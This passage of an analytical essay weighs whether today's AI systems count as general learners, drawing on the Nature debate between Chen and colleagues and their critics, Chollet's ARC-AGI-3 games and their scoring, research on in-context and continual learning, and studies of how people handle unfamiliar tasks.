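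Sutton objects that language models have no goal in the world. Without a goal, he told Patel, nothing makes one action better than another, so the model cannot learn from how its actions turn out. He thinks that understanding how a squirrel learns would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. His objection about goals applies to a model that only imitates text. It is weaker against one trained by reinforcement learning, which has a goal during training, although such a model usually stops learning when its developers release it.

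The physicist David Deutsch rejects the extrapolation argument's assumption that knowledge comes from extending patterns in data. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he recalls seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with "19". When 2000 arrived he was not surprised, because he knew how calendars work. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising them, and that a good explanation applies far beyond the observations that prompted it. He believes machines could do this too, but that nobody will build such a machine by improving prediction from past experience.

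Deutsch's account helps explain how anyone can make correct predictions far outside their data. A theory of how sunlight heats the upper atmosphere could show where the air stops getting colder with height, which the balloon measurements in the earlier example could not. But scientists discovered that change with balloons, around 1900, and explained it later. His view is also hard to turn into a test, because he denies that behaviour alone can define general intelligence.

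### The exchange in *Nature*

Early in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they propose judging machines as we judge each other, from increasingly demanding evidence, which they divide into three levels. A machine reaches the first level by holding an adequate conversation, and the second by winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, but a machine can be generally intelligent without making them, since very few people do. Chen and colleagues conclude that leading language models have reached the first two levels.

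Noema's earlier essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made a similar case by comparing language models to ENIAC, a computer built in 1945. ENIAC was far slower than today's computers, but it was already general-purpose because people could program it for many kinds of task. On this view, later language models may be much better without being any more general in kind.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in a letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. They give their reasons in full in a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations, which test scores do not establish. They cite medical models that still answered correctly when researchers had removed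 key information from the questions, but became unreliable after small changes.

They also argue that similar behaviour can have very different causes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the photographs before. Few would conclude from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable, but when there was little evidence, the humans tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

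The pigeon example shows that success on one kind of test is weak evidence of general intelligence, but it does not rule out other behaviour as good evidence. The qualities that language models lack, according to the letter, such as reliability in new situations, can also be seen in behaviour. So the two sides disagree less about method than they seem to. Chen and colleagues give most weight to how many difficult things a system can do, while their critics give most weight to whether it can be trusted when conditions change.

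The critics have a strong case on reliability. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The critics' argument about mathematics now looks weaker. They attribute AI's successes on Erdős's problems to recombining known techniques, and note that some of these problems were open because they were obscure. But the unit distance conjecture was not obscure, and human mathematicians also recombine known techniques.

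Part of the dispute is about words. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, criticises Chen and colleagues for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and suggests that the question itself may be the bigger problem. The paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many environments, and argues that we cannot place it on a single scale. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. If that is right, asking whether a system has reached general intelligence may have no useful answer.

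Neither side in *Nature* relies mainly on evidence about learning something new. Olympiad medals show what a model can do after training, and a confident mistake about a news source shows a flaw in its abilities.

### A prediction from 2017

Sceptics have also made predictions. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the Keras blog, Chollet wrote that even with millions of descriptions of software products, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the code. He said the same of tasks that need reasoning or long-term planning, "no matter how much data you throw at them". He argued that a network only transforms one space smoothly into another, so it needs training examples packed closely over the whole region where it has to work.

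Chollet was wrong about this. Coding agents built on deep networks now turn written requirements into working programs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, writes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that such agents could transform software engineering.

In Chollet's defence, the networks of 2017 mapped an input to an output in one pass, while today's agents write out their reasoning, run their code and correct it. The foundation reports that in March 2026, language models without such reasoning still did poorly on the first of its tests, which Chollet designed in 2019. So his diagnosis may hold for a single pass through a network. But the systems that overcame the limitation are still deep networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and in 2017 he said that no amount of data would let such networks overcome it.

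### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

In Chollet's first test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games instead. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few controls but no instructions, and must work out even what counts as winning. The games use ideas that people seem to acquire very early, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and they avoid words and cultural symbols.

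When ARC-AGI-3 was released, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

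Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). While playing, GPT-6 Astra described the games in a shorthand it had invented, recording the state of each mechanism and what each control did to it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, took the shorthand as support for his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He called the system impressive but wrote that nobody yet knew how robust its ability was, and that he expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

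### What the scores measure

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the model takes to complete each level, compared with a human baseline:

level score = (the smaller of 1.15 and human actions / model's actions)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level. One that takes five times as many scores 4%, and the organisers stop it there. Later levels count for more. A model with a total below 1% might therefore have solved more than 1% of the levels if it had unlimited moves. A model could score 70.3% by completing every level with about 19% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing others.

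Scores depend heavily on the setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with these two changes, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted setup even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

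The adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. It contains no hints about particular games. Some other setups contain human strategies, which the foundation found transfer poorly between games. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it is efficient in one sense, since it learned each game from no more experience than a person needs. But the score doesn't measure anything else the model used, including computation. The adapted run cost about $19,000 for a set of 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

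Costs of this kind can fall quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records that OpenAI's o3 cost $4,560 per task when it scored 87.5% on the first ARC test, 175 times its cost when it scored 75.7%. A later Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 84.7% for 17 cents per task.

The model's earlier training is a bigger problem for applying Chollet's definition, which puts both prior knowledge and experience in the denominator. If a developer had trained the model on millions of similar games, the new ones would require little more than local generalisation. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number.

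The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by keeping most of the games secret and making them unlike the public ones. Its designers also rejected a game if one short program could solve both it and an existing game. Models could still have practised on the same general kind of game, so a rise from under 1% to over 99% in six months could come from either better learning or targeted training. Researchers also disagree about which ability was holding models back. The foundation thought models could read the grids well enough, whereas *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning.

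A model that does well on one of the tests may do poorly on another. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A better test of efficient learning would use a kind of task that no developer knew about until the day of the test, so each test would work only once.

### Learning from the prompt

GPT-6 Astra's parameters stay the same when it learns a game. All the learning takes place in its context, which is the text it is processing, including its own notes. Whether this counts as learning matters for step 5, because a model that learns from its context is more than a fixed collection of skills.

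One reason for doubt is that examples in a prompt may only remind the model of a task it already knows. When Min and colleagues (2022) gave language models examples with randomly chosen labels, accuracy fell only slightly, so the models had apparently learned little from the labels. But when Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, for instance by marking positive film reviews as negative, large models followed the reversal even though it contradicted what they had learned in training. Small models mostly ignored it.

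Raventós and colleagues (2023) separated recognition from learning more cleanly by training small transformers on prompts that contained pairs of inputs and outputs. In each prompt, a hidden list of weights determined the outputs, apart from random noise, and the model had to predict the output for a further input. Models trained on only a few different lists treated every new prompt as if it came from one of them, and failed on new lists. Models trained on enough different lists began to work out new ones from the examples, almost as accurately as the best statistical method.

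This is direct evidence that training on enough patterns can produce a method for learning new ones, at least within a family of similar tasks. All the tasks here had the same simple form, so the experiment does not show how wide that family can be. Text from the internet contains far more varied tasks, which may be why language models can learn such different things from a prompt.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that took this approach much further. Its agents play ARC-AGI-3 games without training on them. Each agent tries a few actions at a time, then records in files which rules it has confirmed, which hypotheses it has ruled out and which scripts it can reuse. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card. Proposing rules and discarding those that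 fail looks quite like the guessing and criticism that Deutsch says prediction from data cannot provide. He could reply that people designed the procedure, and that a rule for moving coloured blocks is a very modest explanation.

Learning from the prompt is learning by any ordinary standard, because the system gets better at something new through experience. Its main weakness is that the improvement may not last.

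### Keeping what has been learned

Huxiu notes that GPT-6 Astra discards the notation it invents for a game when the game ends, so nothing builds up from one game to the next. The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but neural networks are bad at this.

One problem is forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network to add one to single digits, then to add two. As it learned the new sums, it quickly lost the old ones, because both depended on the same connections. Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps, but requires keeping the old examples and training on them again.

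A network can also gradually lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of picture it had not seen before. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, which is roughly what a network with no hidden layers achieves. The team prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random values. Sutton's criticism is therefore well founded for standard training methods, though the remedy is still a form of gradient descent.

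Developers can also leave the parameters unchanged and let the system keep files, as Frieder's agents do within a game. It's debatable whether files are a good substitute for memory. Someone who reads notes on how to ride a bicycle still cannot ride one, but much professional knowledge is recorded in notes and manuals.

The case of the patient known as H.M. suggests that lasting memory and general intelligence are separate abilities. After brain surgery in 1953, he could hardly form new memories of facts or events, but he could still hold a conversation and follow an argument, and his IQ was above average. Few people would have said he had lost his general intelligence, though he would have been unable to learn a new job in the way Sutton describes. However, he had built up his knowledge through ordinary experience before the operation.

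### How people cope with unfamiliar tasks

Step 4 is too strict if people themselves neither do well on unfamiliar tasks nor correct their mistakes.

An average person would score well below 100% on ARC-AGI-3, even though the foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. Its testers tried 414 candidate games, and the published sets contain 135. The human baseline for a level also leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. If four of the ten testers complete a level, the baseline is the third-best result among those four, even though most testers failed.

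The games were also designed to suit people. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters by changing the appearance of a simple video game without changing its rules. In the original, people could see at a glance that a ladder was for climbing and that spikes were dangerous, and they finished the game in about two minutes. When the researchers disguised such objects, people took more than 20 minutes.

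Expert skill is also narrower than it looks. Chase and Simon (1973) showed players chess positions for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct them from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

People often fail to apply what they know to a new kind of problem, too. Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10% of students thought of this unaided. Others first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads, and about 30% found the answer. The figure rose to roughly 75% when the researchers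 told students that the story would help, so many students had the right pattern in mind but did not recognise that it applied until they were told.

Chollet thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. People are good at finding a short route that visits every point on a map, but worse than a very simple program at finding the longest one. They pack two-dimensional shapes well and three-dimensional shapes less well, and can hardly deal with four dimensions at all. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, since an athlete can do many things that evolution never prepared us for but cannot live on Venus.

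So people do get worse as tasks become less familiar, and would fail a version of step 4 that required them to do well straight away. They are much better at the other half of the requirement, learning from experience. Dubey and colleagues' players were slow, but they explored the disguised game and learned from what happened. People can also take notes, use tools and ask one another for help. A fair comparison should allow machines the same, which is another reason to prefer the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup.

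### Growing errors and general learning

According to step 5, a system whose errors grow with distance is not a general learner. People are a counterexample if we accept that they are general learners, because their errors also grow as tasks become less familiar, although they can correct those errors.

Suppose a learner starts with an error rate of 10% on familiar tasks and 60% on very unfamiliar ones. Every ten attempts with feedback halve its error rate, so after 40 attempts the rates are about 0.6% and 3.8%. The learner is worse at the unfamiliar tasks at every stage, so step 3 is true of it. But it becomes good at whatever it practises, so step 5 is false.

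The opposite can also happen. A pocket calculator adds eight-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, and a network that had learned the column method perfectly could add numbers of any length. Their errors do not grow with distance from any set of examples, so step 3 is false of them. But neither can learn anything else, so step 5's conclusion is true. Chollet makes a similar point about a sorting program proved correct. It works on every list but does not generalise in his sense, because it never encounters uncertainty.

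An error rate measured at one moment therefore cannot show whether a system is a general learner, however far the test is from the training data. Lsusr argues that today's networks cannot solve problems that require extrapolation, inferring what such systems can ever do from how a fixed network performs outside its data. To support that inference, Lsusr would also have to show that the systems cannot recover from their errors. On ARC-AGI-3 they do recover within a game, about as quickly as people do. It is much less certain whether they could do so on a kind of task their developers had never thought of, and still remember the lesson a month later.
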